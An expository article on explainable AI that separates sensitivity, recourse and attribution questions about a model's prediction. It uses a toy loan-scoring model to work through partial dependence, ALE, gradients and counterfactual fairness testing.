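# Three Questions About a Model's Prediction: Sensitivity, Recourse and Attribution

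## A model's prediction and three questions about it

A predictive model is a computer program that takes in facts about a case and returns an estimate, such as how likely a borrower is to repay or whether an X-ray shows disease. Banks, hospitals and employers use these estimates to make decisions about people, and people who get a bad result often want an explanation. They may want to know how a particular change to the facts would have affected the result, what they could do to get a different result next time, or which facts were responsible for the result they got. In explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making model outputs understandable, these are the problems of sensitivity, recourse and attribution, respectively. They require different information and methods, and the right answer to one can be badly wrong as an answer to another.

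### Features, scores and decisions

A model's features are the pieces of information it takes as input, such as a person's income, their number of late payments or, for an image, the brightness of a single pixel. The model computes an output from the features of a case, and when that output is a number it is called the score. The decision is the action that the institution using the model takes after comparing the score with a threshold it has chosen. A lender, for instance, might approve a loan if the score is at or above the threshold and refuse it otherwise. A change in a feature can therefore move the score a long way without changing the decision, if both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, while a change of a single point can turn a refusal into an approval if it brings the score up to the threshold.

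Many models are too complicated to take in by reading them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network (a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units) to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and even that one has 941 adjustable weights. An invented loan model with one line of arithmetic is easier to follow. It has three features, each of which is either 0 or 1. C is 1 if the applicant has a clean payment record, H is 1 if the applicant has a high income, and S is 1 if the applicant has high savings. The formula is

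Score = 20 + 30C + 10H + 10S + 20HS

and the bank approves any application that scores 50 or more. Everyone starts with 20 points. A clean record adds 30, a high income 10 and high savings 10. The last term multiplies H by S, so it is zero unless both are 1, and a person who has both gets 20 points on top of the two separate tens. This is an interaction: the effect of changing one feature depends on the value of another. An applicant with all three points in her favor scores 20 + 30 + 10 + 10 + 20 = 90 and gets the loan.

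The applicant who wants an explanation has none of the three, so the model's input is (0, 0, 0). The score is 20, and the bank refuses the application.

The score includes an interaction because without one it would be a plain sum, which is comparatively easy to explain. In a plain sum, each feature adds its own fixed amount whatever the others are. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods identify a linear model correctly. Problems arise with richer models, including this one because of its product term.

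### The questions as problems with inputs and an output

Write f for the model and x for the case at hand. A sensitivity question takes f, x and a specified change that turns x into some other input x′. The answer is the change in output, f(x′) − f(x), or, for someone who cares only about the decision, whether the decision flips. There is nothing to search for, because the person asking supplies the change. Anyone who can run the model can run it twice and subtract. The refused applicant might ask what high savings would do to the score with everything else as it is. The change can also be a whole range of values for one feature, in which case the answer is a curve. (Statisticians also call a test's true positive rate its "sensitivity", which is a different thing.)

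Besides the model and the case, a recourse question requires a desired decision, a set of actions open to the person, and a cost for each action. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) treats this as an optimization problem in which the goal is to find, among the feasible actions a for a person with features x, the one with the smallest cost(a; x) that flips the prediction. Taking no action has zero cost, and a larger action never has a lower cost than a smaller one. A feature is actionable if the person can change it within stated limits, which rules out a date of birth, for example. If no feasible action flips the prediction, the answer is "none exists", which is a finding about the model as much as about the person. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) contains a small example with two yes-or-no features, one of which is whether the person is 60 or older. For people aged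 60 or older, the model returns the unfavorable output at both values of the other feature, so changing that feature does not change their prediction.

Two people with the same features may also have different recourse if, for example, one can take a second job and the other can't because they are looking after a parent. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* defines the cost function and the set of actions in terms of the features x, so they reflect this difference only if a feature records it.

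The answer to an attribution question is one number per feature, given a model, a case and a baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines this answer as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the prediction at x, relative to a baseline input x′. A baseline is needed because measuring a feature's contribution means comparing the case with one where that feature is absent, and most models have no way of leaving a feature out. An income field, for example, always holds some value. For networks that recognize objects in photographs, the usual stand-in for absence is an all-black image. Bilodeau and colleagues allow the baseline to be a whole distribution of inputs, such as the model's training data. One could compare the loan applicant with a person who has all three points in her favor or with the average past customer. Neither choice is a mistake,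 but the two will generally produce different numbers.

Even with a baseline, "contribution" needs a definition that specifies how to divide the 20 points that income and savings add only in combination. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features can switch from their baseline to their actual values. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list the notion of importance and the choice of baseline as the two details that anyone using an attribution method must settle. For methods that search for changes that would produce a different prediction, the corresponding detail is the measure of cost.

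| Question | What it takes | What it returns | The refused applicant's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | model, case, specified change | change in output | What would high savings do to my score? |
| Recourse | model, case, desired decision, possible actions, their costs | an action, or "none exists" | What can I do to get the loan? |
| Attribution | model, case, baseline | one number per feature | How much of my low score is due to my payment record? |

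### Earlier lists of questions

Other writers have divided up explanation in similar ways, but none of their lists matches this one exactly. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) starts from what the law already demands of human decision-makers and holds that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors in the decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently (or two different-looking ones the same). The first question is about attribution, though it doesn't mention a baseline. The second is about sensitivity, measured on the decision rather than the score.

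Doshi-Velez and colleagues' question about similar cases concerns consistency. They write that a bank may properly treat income as decisive, but that we might not want it to rely on income to different degrees in apparently similar cases. This probably doesn't require a new kind of formal problem. It becomes a sensitivity question if we treat the second applicant as the specified change, or an attribution question if we treat that applicant as the baseline. Their list has no question about recourse, although they mention that explanations can be useful when they change later decisions for the better.

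Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should help a person understand why a decision was made, give grounds to contest it, and show what could change to get the desired result in future under the current model. They propose a single form of answer for all three purposes. In their loan example, the bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. This statement could serve more than one purpose. An applicant who earns £46,000 can contest the error, and one who expects a raise has a target. But the statement does not show how much of the refusal was due to income and how much to other factors. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that such statements describe only some of the dependencies between a decision and the facts behind it.

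Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, drew up a bank of questions that existing methods could answer and used it in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. The bank has nine categories. Four are about the whole system: its training data, output, performance and overall logic. The other five are about a single prediction: "Why", "Why not", "What if", "How to be that" (what would have to change to get a different prediction) and "How to still be this" (what could change without altering it). They match "Why" mainly with attribution methods, and "What if" is the sensitivity question. "How to be that" is close to recourse, but it covers the smallest change to the input and doesn't include which actions are possible or how hard those actions would be for the person.

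In one of their interviews, a practitioner described an attribution that left a sensitivity question unanswered. The practitioner had tried LIME, a popular attribution method, on sales forecasts for clothing. LIME would attribute a poor forecast to the boot cut, but the practitioner wanted to know, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?" Such questions were rare in the study, where only 3 of the 170 user questions collected belonged to the "What if" and "How to be" group. I think that number is weak evidence about loan applicants, because the interviewees were designers speaking for their users, and the products mostly supported analysts and other professionals. A follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), turned the question bank into a procedure in which a product team first collects users' questions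 and then picks methods to match.

Recent papers still list similar questions. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) lists why, why-not, what-if, how-to and global-pattern questions. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) asked people four questions about "Alex", an applicant with a score of 31 who wanted a higher credit card limit. Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? Did the current value of a given feature push the score up or down? If that value rose and the rest stayed the same, would the score be higher or lower? What could Alex change to get a 50? The first two questions are about attribution, the third is about sensitivity, and the fourth is about recourse but ignores how hard the changes would be to make. The researchers showed participants three standard types of explanation, and none of them can be used to answer all four questions correctly.

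### Two uses of "counterfactual"

Much of the confusion between sensitivity and recourse comes from the word "counterfactual", which is used for both. In *From What Ifs to Insights*, Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) define a counterfactual as an IF-THEN statement in which the IF part is untrue or unrealized and the THEN part describes the potential outcome. To answer a sensitivity question, we fix the IF part (high savings) and compute the THEN part (the new score), whereas for a recourse question we fix the THEN part (approval) and search for an IF part that produces it.

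Shmueli and colleagues use the contrast to separate two fields. Researchers in causal inference, who estimate the effects of treatments and policies, choose the IF and want to know the THEN, while researchers in explainable AI want to know the IF. This split is a little too simple for explainable AI, where "counterfactual" can refer to either. Bilodeau and colleagues use "counterfactual model behaviour" to mean the model's output at altered values of a feature, which is a THEN. They also use "recourse" for the task of telling whether raising or lowering a feature would help, which is a sensitivity question by the definitions above. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) starts from what would need to change for the decision to be different, which is an IF. Liao and colleagues call both "What if" and "How to be that" counterfactual questions, and put them on the same card in their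 interviews.

Wachter and colleagues had to deal with the ambiguity in 2017. Matt Kusner and others proposed a fairness test that also used counterfactuals. It counts a decision as fair only if changing the person's race or sex would leave the decision the same. Wachter and colleagues instead looked for changes that would alter the decision. Their kind of result is now usually called a counterfactual explanation, meaning an altered input, usually close to the original, that receives a different decision.

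A counterfactual explanation does not by itself provide recourse. For example, one computed for a law student in the data was that the model would predict an average grade if the student had an entrance exam score of 33.5 and were white. This is alarming information about the model and possibly grounds for a complaint, but it is useless as advice because the student cannot change race.

### Input changes and world changes

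The "if" is also ambiguous. It can mean an input change, which edits one field of the input and holds the rest fixed, or a world change, which alters something in the world and lets the effects reach the other features. The definition in Wachter and colleagues uses an input change, since it requires that "all other variables had remained constant".

In the loan example, editing the income input sets H to 1 and leaves C and S at 0. If the applicant actually finds a better-paid job, H also becomes 1, but after a year on the higher salary S may well be 1 too, and the applicant may have stopped missing payments. The model then receives different features from those the edit produced. A sensitivity question can be about an edit to the input or a change in the world, so the person asking should say which. Baseline attribution methods use edited inputs, whereas recourse concerns changes in the world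 because it is about what a person does.

Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) build *A survey of algorithmic recourse* on this difference. Their rejected applicant asks "Why was I rejected the loan?" and "What can I do in order to get the loan in the future?" They reword these as "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?" and "What actions would have led me to develop this profile?" Here "why" leads to a search for an IF, whereas Liao and colleagues match it mainly with attribution, so the word alone is not enough to identify which problem to solve. Finding a profile requires only the model, while finding actions also requires a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about how each of the person's characteristics affects the others. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) uses the same two questions, asked by a 38-year-old homeowner who wants to renovate.

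Most of the more than 50 technical papers in the Karimi survey look for profiles. Treating a profile as a plan can produce advice that people can't act on. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) gives the example of telling people to "lower their age".

Wachter and colleagues knew that they were treating the features as independent, and they defend it. One use of their explanations is to let people check the data for errors, and changing one feature alone is right for that purpose, because correcting a wrong income in the bank's file changes only that field. They add that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to convey to the public. Karimi and colleagues agree that such models are hard to build, because observational data alone cannot identify the causal structure that recommendations depend on. But an applicant planning the next two years still needs some of that structure.

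## The sensitivity question: how the output responds to a specified change

The most direct way to answer a sensitivity question is to edit the input, run the model again and compare the two outputs. The loan model has only three yes-or-no features, so seven runs cover every possible edit to the refused applicant's input of (0, 0, 0).

| Features set to 1 | New score | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
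| C (clean record) | 50 | +30 | approved |
| H (high income) | 30 | +10 | refused |
| S (high savings) | 30 | +10 | refused |
| C and H | 60 | +40 | approved |
| C and S | 60 | +40 | approved |
| H and S | 60 | +40 | approved |
| C, H and S | 90 | +70 | approved |

A clean record adds 30 to the score and a high income adds 10, and together they add 40. Income and savings interact, because each adds 10 alone but the two together add 40. Someone who tested one feature at a time and added up the results would expect income and savings to bring the score to 40, which is a refusal, but they actually bring it to 60, and the bank approves.

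One-at-a-time tests do even worse if the bank reveals only its decisions. Changing H alone or S alone leaves the refusal in place, so neither feature seems to matter. This problem relates to two of the assumptions that *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) lists for methods that explain a model by editing its inputs: the output must be continuous, and it must change when only a few features change.

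Testing every combination would solve the problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra yes-or-no feature. A model with 20 of them has more than a million possible inputs. Testing all 190 pairs of features is practical, though it misses effects that appear only when three features change at once. The results also apply only to the case the tester started from. For an applicant who already has high savings, a high income adds 30 points instead of 10.

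### Curves for one person and for the average

For a feature with thousands of possible values, such as income in pounds, the answer is a curve. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which plots the model's output for one person as the chosen feature steps through a range of values. The person's other features stay at their actual values, and nothing is averaged across people.

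A plot with one curve for each person in a data set can reveal interactions, which a single curve can't because the other features are held fixed. If the feature has no interactions, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height. Where they cross or diverge, the feature's effect depends on something else about the person. Goldstein and colleagues also suggest shifting the curves so they all start from zero, which makes differences in shape easier to see.

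The partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of these curves. It shows what the average output would be if everyone in the data had the same income and kept their other features. Suppose half of the bank's applicants have high savings. A high income adds 30 points for them and 10 for the others, so the plot shows a rise of 20 points, even though no applicant's output rises by that amount.

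Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which increasing one feature lowered the outcome in about half the cases and raised it equally steeply in the rest, depending on the sign of another feature. They fitted a standard tree-based model to the data. Its partial dependence plot was nearly flat, as if the feature had no effect, but the individual curves sloped up or down.

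The same thing happened with real data from 156 patients in a depression trial, who received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, switching the treatment made no difference to the model's prediction, but for individual patients it moved the predicted score up or down by as much as 3 points on a standard depression scale, a clinically significant amount. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore recommends showing individual curves alongside partial dependence, or drawing separate plots for different values of a second feature.

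### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence has another problem when features are correlated. It combines each value of the chosen feature with every person's other features, which produces some combinations that nobody has. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wage prediction, gives the example of long job tenure and young age. To plot the effect of tenure, the method would have to use the model's prediction for a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

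Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed how inaccurate partial dependence curves can be when features are strongly correlated. He generated 200 points with two features, x₁ and x₂, that were almost equal at every point, and an outcome of exactly x₁ + x₂². No point had a low x₁ and a high x₂, and a decision tree fitted to the data badly overestimated the outcome there. The partial dependence curve for x₁ included those predictions in its average, so it was much too high at low values of x₁. Apley then fitted neural networks to 50 new data sets of the same kind, with some noise added. Many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

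Averaging the predictions only over people who really have the value in question avoids the strange combinations, but the resulting curve also includes the effects of correlated features. In Apley's example, points with a high x₁ also have a high x₂, so the curve for x₁ includes most of the effect of x₂.

Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages differences between predictions instead of the predictions themselves. It divides the feature's range into narrow intervals. For each person in an interval, it runs the model twice, once with the feature at the lower end and once at the upper end, keeping the person's other features at their actual values. It averages the differences within each interval, then adds up the averages from left to right to make a curve. For an interval from 0.30 to 0.32, each difference in the example is (0.32 + x₂²) − (0.30 + x₂²) = 0.02. The x₂ terms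 cancel, and each point stays close to its original position in the data. For all 50 neural networks, the ALE curves were close to the true effects.

The method also takes less computation. It runs the model twice per person, whereas partial dependence runs it once per person for every value on the horizontal axis. For a census data set of 30,162 people that Apley uses, and 50 values, the method needs about 60,000 runs and partial dependence needs about 1.5 million.

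Each stretch of an ALE curve is computed from different people, so the curve may not describe what would happen to any one of them. Apley considers a model that multiplies two correlated features, x₁x₂, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The slope of the output with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 0.8x₁ among people with a given x₁ if the correlation is 0.8. Adding up these average slopes gives the ALE curve 0.4(x₁² − 1), which rises by 1.6 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2. For a person whose x₂ is −1, the same change lowers the output by 2. Partial dependence gives a flat line. Apley doesn't think either curve is clearly better here and recommends looking at the two features together.

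ALE also requires a feature's values to have an order, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) points out that categories usually have no natural one. ALE needs a lot of data because each interval contains only some of it. In simulations, *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) found that ALE's accuracy depends especially strongly on sample size. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to draw these curves from training data or held-out data. In the simulations, the bias from using training data was negligible, and the larger sample usually mattered more.

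### The gradient

The gradient at a given input is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed the gradient as an explanation for models that output a probability. A positive slope means that a slight increase in the feature raises the probability, and the larger the slope, the faster the probability rises. A slope's size depends on the feature's units, so a slope per pound of income is a thousand times smaller than the same slope per thousand pounds.

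For a neural network, one backward pass through the model computes the slopes for all features at once, so the gradient takes little compute. But this requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell predictions over the internet often don't give. The gradient is also uninformative where the output is flat. A decision tree's output is a series of flat steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, as is the slope of a bank's approve-or-refuse decision.

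The main danger is using the slope to predict the effect of a large change. If we let the loan model's features take values between 0 and 1, its slopes at (0, 0, 0) are 30 for C, 10 for H and 10 for S. Adding the slopes for H and S gives 20 points for income and savings together, which repeats the mistake of one-at-a-time testing. A slope can also be zero even though a larger change would affect the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, but lowering the feature to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

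Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether a feature matters if the change is small enough, though how small depends on the model. In experiments, they moved one feature by up to a tenth of its range in each direction and checked whether the gradient correctly predicted which direction gave the higher output. It did much better than guessing on some tabular data sets, but was close to chance on images.

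In deep networks, the slopes can also differ greatly between nearly identical inputs. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, describes the resulting maps as noisy and discontinuous. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. The average slope over these nearby inputs is steadier, but it may differ from the slope at the actual input.

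### How many edits are enough

If a feature has a continuous range of values, nobody can test them all, and an effect could be hiding between two tested points. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how likely this is. They suppose that the model's output changes at most L times as fast as the feature, and consider edits within a range of length δ. Either no edit in the range raises the output, or at least one raises it by ε or more. The test is to pick n values at random from the range, run the model on each, and report an effect if the output rises even once. It can't give a false alarm, since any rise it finds is real. Its chance of finding an effect that exists (the true positive rate) is

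1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The formula comes from L, the limit on how fast the output can change. If the output is up by ε at some point, it can't fall back to its old level within a distance of ε/L on either side. Any query in this window of width 2ε/L will detect the effect, and a random query lands in it with probability 2ε/(Lδ).

If L = 1, the range is δ = 0.05 and the effect is ε = 0.01, then the window is 0.02 wide and each query has a 40% chance of landing in it. The probability that five queries all miss is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the test finds the effect about 92% of the time.

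This assumes that the whole window fits inside the range. If the output is flat until the very end of the range and then rises, half of the window falls outside. Each query then has only a 20% chance of success, five queries find the effect 67% of the time, and it takes 12 to get back above 92%. The calculation also requires knowing L, which people rarely know for a large neural network.

The number of queries needed grows quickly when an effect depends on several features at once. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark that covers ten pixels of an X-ray. A query has to land in the window for all ten pixels, which has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. They say that roughly 20,000 queries give a true positive rate above 90%, though the formula gives about 22,000. If the effect is in a corner of the range, the window is half as wide for each pixel, and the number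 of queries rises to about 22 million.

A cleverer search would need fewer queries, but the number would still grow exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove this lower bound for any method that learns about the model only by querying it. With the numbers in their example, the lower bound is about 920 queries for a 90% true positive rate with no false alarms. Testing the ten pixels separately, at five queries each, would take only 50 queries but miss a model that reacts only to the watermark as a whole.

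### Edited inputs that could not occur

All these methods run the model on invented inputs. Rawal and colleagues note that this assumes the model responds to invented data as it does to real data. This assumption is often unjustified, because training only shapes a model's behavior on inputs like those in the training data.

The loan example shows why. Suppose that in all of the bank's past data, the people with high incomes were exactly the people with high savings. Then these three formulas give identical scores for every past customer:

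- 20 + 30C + 10H + 10S + 20HS
- 20 + 30C + 40H
- 20 + 30C + 40S

The data don't favor any of the three formulas, and the bank could have ended up with any of them. But if we change the refused applicant's income and leave her savings low, the first formula adds 10 points, the second adds 40 and the third adds nothing. The edit correctly shows how the bank's formula responds, whichever one it uses. We learn very little from it about how the bank has treated its customers, since all three formulas give the same results for them.

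Gradients have this problem too, because even a tiny change can point in a direction that real data never take. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) compares two models that agree on every input that can occur, one of which ignores a certain feature. All four gradient-based methods in the paper still gave that feature a non-zero score in the other model. The paper counts this as a failure, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe the model's behavior on real data. The non-zero score would be useful to someone checking what the model would do with a corrupted file.

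With images, it is often unclear how to make the edit. A tester who wants to know whether the background matters can black it out, blur it or replace it, and the results may differ. *DECAF* (You, 2026) measured how image classifiers respond as two pictures that differ in one respect gradually come into view. Changing only how the pictures came into view increased the total response by nearly 80%, although the finished pictures were the same.

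Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each person's actual value on their curve. Where a curve has no marks nearby, the model is extrapolating. In a model of white wine quality, the predicted score for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH increased, then rose. No low-alcohol wines in the data had a pH that high, so the rise probably reflected the pattern for stronger wines.

Whether to discard sensitivity results for inputs that no honest applicant would submit depends on the purpose. Tests for adversarial changes are designed to find such inputs, because an attacker can submit them. A lender who wants to know how the model will treat next month's applicants should give these results little weight.

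### Holding the other features fixed or letting them respond

Even when an edited input is realistic, making the change in the world may produce a different input, because other features may change too. Editing only the refused applicant's income adds 10 points, and she is still refused. If a better-paid job also leads to high savings, she gains 40 points and is approved. If it leads to a clean record as well, she gains 70 and is also approved.

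Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) show in *Causal Dependence Plots* that the two approaches can even give effects in opposite directions. In their invented example, parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary. Leaving out random variation, F = 2P³ and salary = F − P². Suppose a model has learned the salary formula exactly, and P rises from 0.5 to 1. If funding is held fixed, the predicted salary falls by 0.75. If funding responds, it rises by 1.75, and the predicted salary rises by 1.

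They prove that partial dependence measures the first of these, known in causal inference as the natural direct effect. For the second, they propose a total dependence plot, which requires a causal model of how the features affect each other but not of how they affect the outcome. For each person, the method sets the chosen feature to a new value, uses the causal model to work out how that person's other features would change, and runs the predictive model on the result.

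Holding the other features fixed is the right choice for finding out how the program uses a field, as when an applicant checks the bank's file for errors. But the result can look odd as a statement about the world. For example, a model might predict the weight of flour in a bowl by subtracting the weight of the empty bowl from the weight of the full one. Raising the recorded weight of the empty bowl by 100 grams, with the other reading fixed, lowers the prediction by 100 grams. If the bowl were really 100 grams heavier, both readings would rise by 100 grams and the prediction would stay the same.

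The bowl's weight is a suppressor variable. It has no association with the amount of flour, but the model uses it to cancel out something irrelevant in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists partial dependence and gradients among the methods that give such features non-zero importance. This importance correctly describes the formula but misleads anyone looking for causes of the outcome. Loftus and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on the data from their salary example. With funding fixed, the predicted salary rose with parents' income, although the true direct effect was negative.

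Some features can't be held fixed at all. Loftus and colleagues mention population, GDP and GDP per capita, where changing one necessarily changes another.

Correlations can't replace a causal model, because they don't show what causes what. Suppose we change one feature and give the others the values that usually go with it. If high earners at the bank tend to have high savings, this method will add savings when we raise income and add income when we raise savings. A raise may well help someone save, but moving an inheritance into a savings account won't get them a better-paid job. ALE doesn't solve this problem either. It uses correlations to decide which people to average over, but it still holds each person's other features fixed. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that when features are highly correlated, setting them by correlation often gives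 drastically different results from treating them as independent, and that both approaches have serious flaws.

The causal model may be wrong. When several are plausible, Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the curve under each of them and showing the range. For the refused applicant, a causal model in which higher income leads to savings gives a score of 60 after a raise, and one in which it doesn't gives 30. The bank's threshold of 50 lies between these scores, so whether a raise would get her the loan depends on whether it would lead her to save, which can't be determined by querying the predictive model.

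## Testing for discrimination and robustness by changing the input

People who test models for discrimination or robustness are asking sensitivity questions. They choose a change to the input before they run the model, and they have a standard for how the output should respond. For example, changing an applicant's race in a bank's file should not change the decision, and adding a hospital's watermark to a chest X-ray should not change the diagnosis. If the output does change, the tester has found a fault without having to understand the rest of the model.

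A recourse search would miss these faults because it considers only changes that a person could make, and nobody can change their race. An attribution could give race a share of the score, but the tester couldn't determine from that share whether the decision would have been different if the person's race were different.

For some input changes, it is hard to say how much a model's output should move. Lakkaraju, Valluru and Srivastava (2025), in *Holistic Explainable AI (H-XAI)*, halved the loan amounts in a set of German credit applications, and the model's output moved 0.06 toward approval on average. To judge such results, they build two reference models, one that predicts at random and one that decides purely by a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex that should not affect the decision. If the model under test behaves much like the biased one, it may be unfair.

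### Paired tests

A paired test runs the model on two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute. Researchers first used the idea on people. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported an experiment in which they answered job advertisements with invented résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Experiments like this compare averages over many employers because an employer would notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names, whereas a researcher can run a model on one résumé under a hundred names.

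A tester sometimes has to change more than one field. If a tester changes "male" to "female" but leaves the relationship field at "husband", the model receives an input unlike anything in its training data. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) therefore also changes "husband" to "wife", and counts a decision as discriminatory if changing only the protected attribute and the fields that logically depend on it flips the decision.

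Even if a model gives the same output for both inputs in every tested pair, it may not do so for other pairs. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) searches for such pairs. It makes several copies of a neural network, gives them the same non-protected features but different values for the protected attributes, and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ.

### Proxies

A paired test detects only the use of the fields it edits. A model can also pick up a protected attribute through a proxy, which is another feature that carries information about it. Suppose A is a protected attribute with the value 0 or 1, and people with A = 1 earn more because employers favor them. Income in thousands is

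Income = 40 + 10A + U

where U stands for everything else that affects a person's income. A lender's model approves anyone with an income of 45 or more and never reads A.

An applicant with A = 0 and U = 2 has an income of 42, and the lender refuses her. Editing the field A in her file doesn't change the decision, and the same is true for every other applicant, so the model passes the paired test. But if A had actually been 1, her income would have been 52 and the lender would have approved her.

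If U is spread evenly between −10 and 10 in both groups, the lender approves 25% of the people with A = 0 and 75% of those with A = 1. Half the people in each group would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group.

A model can discriminate even if its input never included the protected attribute. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call leaving the attribute out "fairness through unawareness" and give an example of how it fails. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. People of a certain race like red cars too, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If an insurer predicts more accidents for red cars and charges more for them, it will overcharge these people without knowing anyone's race.

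Language models have the same problem with text. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for predictions and found that some were less accurate for certain groups of people. Withholding the protected attributes didn't remove these disparities, and changing the attributes' values hardly affected them. One model, gpt-4o-mini, invented more values for women and young employees when it did not have the attributes.

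### Counterfactual fairness

The change that the paired test missed in the income example was a world change. Kusner and colleagues base their definition of fairness on changes of this kind. A decision is counterfactually fair to an individual if it is the same in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for a person with protected attribute a and other features x,

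P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other possible value a′. Ŷ(A←a′) is the model's output after an intervention that sets A to a′ and lets the effects reach the person's other features. The condition after the bar is the same on both sides because both concern the same person, with the features she actually has.

We can work out what would have happened in three steps. First, we find U, which must be 42 − 40 = 2 because the refused applicant's income is 42 and her A is 0. Second, we set A to 1 and keep U at 2. Third, we recompute everything that depends on A, which gives an income of 52 and an approval. The decision changes, so the model is not counterfactually fair to her.

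Kusner and colleagues prove that a model is counterfactually fair if it uses only things that the protected attribute does not affect. In the example, that means U. The lender can't observe U directly, but income minus 10A equals 40 + U, so it could approve anyone for whom income − 10A is at least 40. This rule is counterfactually fair, but it fails the paired test:

| Rule | Result for this applicant | After editing only the field A | If A had been 1 in the world |
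|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if income ≥ 45 | refused | refused | approved |
| Approve if income − 10A ≥ 40 | approved | refused | approved |

The two tests give opposite results for each rule. The same is true in the red car example. Kusner and colleagues show that, in a linear version of it, an insurer that uses both race and car color is in effect predicting from aggressiveness alone, which is fair by their definition, while using car color alone is unfair.

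One objection to the corrected lending rule is that it deliberately treats the groups differently, requiring an income of 40 from people with A = 0 and 50 from people with A = 1. And if income matters for repayment, an applicant who earns 42 has 42 to repay with, whatever the reason for it. Kusner and colleagues accept that their definition can rule out even a perfect prediction of who will default. If a protected attribute leads to default because employers are prejudiced, they think a fair decision should not pass that disadvantage on. They also mention versions of the definition that allow some of the attribute's effects to count and exclude others. Someone then has to decide which effects are legitimate, since this can't be determined from the causal model.

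### Whether race or sex can be changed

The definition depends on a sentence of the form "if this person had been of another race". Some statisticians and philosophers doubt that such sentences have a clear meaning. Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something can be a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment, which excludes race and sex. A common reply, which James Greiner and Donald Rubin developed in 2011, is to study the effect of perceived race instead. A researcher can influence what race an employer perceives by choosing the name on a résumé.

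This works well for paired tests but not for the income example, where the lender's model never receives A as an input and the difference comes from years of earlier treatment by other people.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann go further in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal diagram treats sex as a separate trait that causes effects such as a lower salary. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society. On this view, there is no U that would stay the same for an applicant in both worlds, because removing everything that follows from her sex would also remove her sex.

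Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed a partial answer in 2016. They suggested treating race as a bundle of components, such as neighborhood, dialect and skin color. Some of these can change, so researchers can study their effects separately. They can ask, for example, how growing up in a different neighborhood would have affected a person's income, but no single component's effect is the effect of race as a whole.

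A practical objection applies even if race can be a cause. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. Whether a decision counts as fair can depend on that choice. If A adds 2 to income instead of 10, the refused applicant would have earned 44 in the other world and the lender would still have refused her, so its decision was counterfactually fair.

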